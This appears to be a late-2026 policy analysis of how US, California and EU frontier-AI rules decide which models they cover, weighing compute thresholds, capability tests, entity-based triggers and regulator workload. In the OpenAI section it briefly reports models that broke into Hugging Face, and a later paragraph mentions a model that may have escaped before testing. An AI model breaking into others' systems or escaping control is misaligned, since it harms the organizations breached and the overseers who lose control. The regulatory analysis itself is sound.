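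The think tank concludes that the framework amounts to licensing and wants Congress to require disclosure and access to the courts. The export controls are weak evidence about the framework, because they rest on a separate legal power and came before the framework was finished. But they give developers a good reason to cooperate, and they may be hard to challenge in court because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules on judicial review of agencies.

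Two articles in the legal journal Just Security criticize the order from opposite directions. One warns that the NSA can designate models under a secret procedure, after which the government and the developer could keep a model within a small circle indefinitely. The other argues that a voluntary system cannot bind a developer that doesn't want to be bound. Both criticisms can be right, because the framework's power over a company depends on how much that company has to fear from the government.

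*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration met its 1 August deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covers among the things the public did not know. The administration has kept to a cooperative approach. When it announced another executive order and an industry accord on 29 September, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

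Because of the secrecy, a developer cannot determine for itself whether the order covers its model and has to ask. In California, a developer can at least compare the number of operations used in training with the 10^26 threshold.

### OpenAI's request to California

In August 2026, a month after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor them for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

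The reported request would change when duties begin and which events matter, but not the compute threshold or the decision-maker. It would fix the more likely reason the July incident was not reportable, which was that nobody had been injured, but it would not help if the models were below 10^26 operations. A half-trained model may not yet be a frontier model under SB 53, so the amendment would also need to count planned compute for models, as the law already does for developers.

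### Anthropic's draft federal bill

A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress would change the threshold. Politico published the draft on 16 October. 24/7 Wall St., relaying a post by David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, reports that the draft treats models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. The EU uses the same figure, and the states' threshold is ten times higher.

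The draft would also change who enforces the rules. It would override state frontier laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). Independent evaluators would check developers' models, and the Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a dangerous one. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department, whereas EU courts tend to defer to the Commission.

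Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Commerce could designate a model as covered, so developers would apparently still classify themselves, using a lower threshold. The draft also sets a separate threshold for blocking a model that is already covered. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), a court could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

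Safety advocates mostly attacked the blocking procedure and the override of state laws. Hashim adds that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. This is a serious weakness in a law that relies on a fixed number, because state legislatures could no longer correct that number either. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part on state laws. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, also said it was probably time to reconsider the harm threshold, in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

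### Sacks's objection

Sacks objects that the 10^25 FLOP threshold would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley. He repeated the criticism on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive outlined principles for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks argued that leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold, and that established companies could afford compliance more easily than small ones.

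Anthropic does not appear to have answered him directly, but its disclosure about Claude four days later is a good reply to the first point. A threshold close to 10^27 would miss the leading Claude models that used less than 10^26 operations, as the states' threshold already does.

The disclosure does not resolve the cost problem. If compliance costs $3 million a year, it takes 15 percent of the revenue of a startup that earns $20 million and 0.15 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $2 billion. A revenue test like the states' would solve most of this problem by reserving the expensive duties for large developers. Raising the threshold above 5 × 10^25 FLOP would exempt both a leading developer that used that much compute efficiently and a startup that used the same amount to train a mediocre model, because, as Sacks rightly says, compute alone cannot distinguish them.

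### Alternatives to a compute threshold

**Capability tests.** A law could cover any model that passes a test of dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. This would cover efficient and distilled models and leave out large models that perform poorly. But the result comes late, when the model may already have escaped or been stolen, and a developer can tune its score on a known test. The NSA's classified benchmark makes tuning harder, but it also prevents developers from predicting the result. Publishing the kinds of ability tested and the passing standard, while keeping the questions secret, would partly solve this.

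A law could cover companies instead of models, based on their spending or revenue. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a version of this for the Carnegie Endowment in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), with spending on AI research and development as one possible trigger. Auditors already know how to check accounts, and the duties could apply to all of a covered company's models, not only its largest. The main objection is that a small company can build a dangerous model cheaply, especially by distilling someone else's. Spending can also be hard to define. For example, if a cloud company gives a startup computing in exchange for shares, the law has to specify how to value that computing.

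Developers above a low threshold, say 10^25 operations, could send a short notice with their compute total and test results, and an agency could then decide whether the heavier duties apply. This would give officials the information that the states now lack, without imposing the full set of duties on every startup. Officials could also misuse their discretion, for example to burden a company that had criticized the government. The dispute over the executive order shows why developers worry about that. Published criteria, written reasons and a right to go to court would reduce the risk.

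The third option resembles the EU's system, but with a different default. In the EU, the heavier duties apply until the Commission releases the model from them. A legislature could instead exempt the model unless the agency decides otherwise within, for example, 60 days. That would spare developers of models behind the frontier months of unnecessary compliance, but an overworked agency would miss dangerous models by running out of time.

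### Could a regulator decide case by case?

Whether an agency would run out of time depends on how many models it has to examine. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast how many models will have passed each threshold by the end of 2028. The table compares their 90 percent confidence ranges with the number of models that Epoch AI was tracking in May 2026. The last column spreads the difference over the 31 months between the two dates.

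| Threshold | Tracked in May 2026 | Forecast for the end of 2028 | New models per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | About 18 | 103 to 306 | 33 to 111 |
| 10^26 | 3 | 45 to 148 | 16 to 56 |

The projections Crowell & Moring cited in July 2026 are broadly consistent with the second row. All of these figures are uncertain. Epoch AI's count omits models whose developers publish too little about them, so some of the "new" models already exist. If outsiders have overestimated other companies' compute as they did Anthropic's, fewer models than expected will pass 10^26.

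If a full decision, with testing and a hearing, takes one person a year, decisions at the 10^25 threshold would occupy nearly all of the 36 people in the EU's evaluation unit under the low forecast. Under the high forecast, they would require three times as many. Full case-by-case review would therefore be unrealistic at the unit's current size.

A short screening is much more manageable. If one person could check a notice in two weeks, and one model in ten needed a full decision, the agency would need only about 16 people even under the high forecast. It could save more time by reviewing closely related models from one developer together. A low threshold for notice therefore looks practical as long as the agency can dismiss most cases quickly. It would work badly if every developer contested the result.

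A moving threshold would also limit the number of covered models. Kumar and Manning estimated that a rule covering only models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far would capture about 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. But a developer would need to know its competitors' compute to apply the rule. And if the largest run has used 10^27 operations, the rule would exclude most of the Claude models released in 2026.

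### Changing the EU threshold

The EU can change its threshold without passing a new law. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example if algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission can also supplement the Act's benchmarks and indicators this way. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have adopted or formally proposed such an act.

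Under Article 97, the Commission must consult experts from the member states before it adopts a new threshold. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can then block the threshold by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. If the Commission adopted a new threshold in mid-January 2027, it could take effect in mid-April, or in mid-July with an extension. California would probably need until January 2028 to make the same change.

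Whether to raise or lower the threshold is a harder question. The EU's test compares a model with the most advanced ones, so growth in the largest training runs supports raising it. But better algorithms now let a model match the most advanced ones with less compute, which supports lowering it. Anthropic's disclosure makes a rise to 10^26 look particularly risky, since it would remove the presumption from models that were among the most capable in the world.

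Raising the threshold to 10^26 would also leave the AI Office with less information, because the developer of a model at 6 × 10^25 would no longer have to notify the office. The Commission cannot use Article 51(3) to raise the threshold for the heavier duties while keeping the one for notices at 10^25, because both depend on the same test in the Act. Separating them would require an amendment by the Parliament and the Council.

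A safer change would keep the 10^25 FLOP threshold and add a benchmark score as a second indicator of high-impact capabilities. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP that scored close to the leading models could then face the same presumption as a model above the threshold, and its provider would have to notify the Commission. This notice would come later than one based on compute, because the provider wouldn't know the score until it had trained the model.
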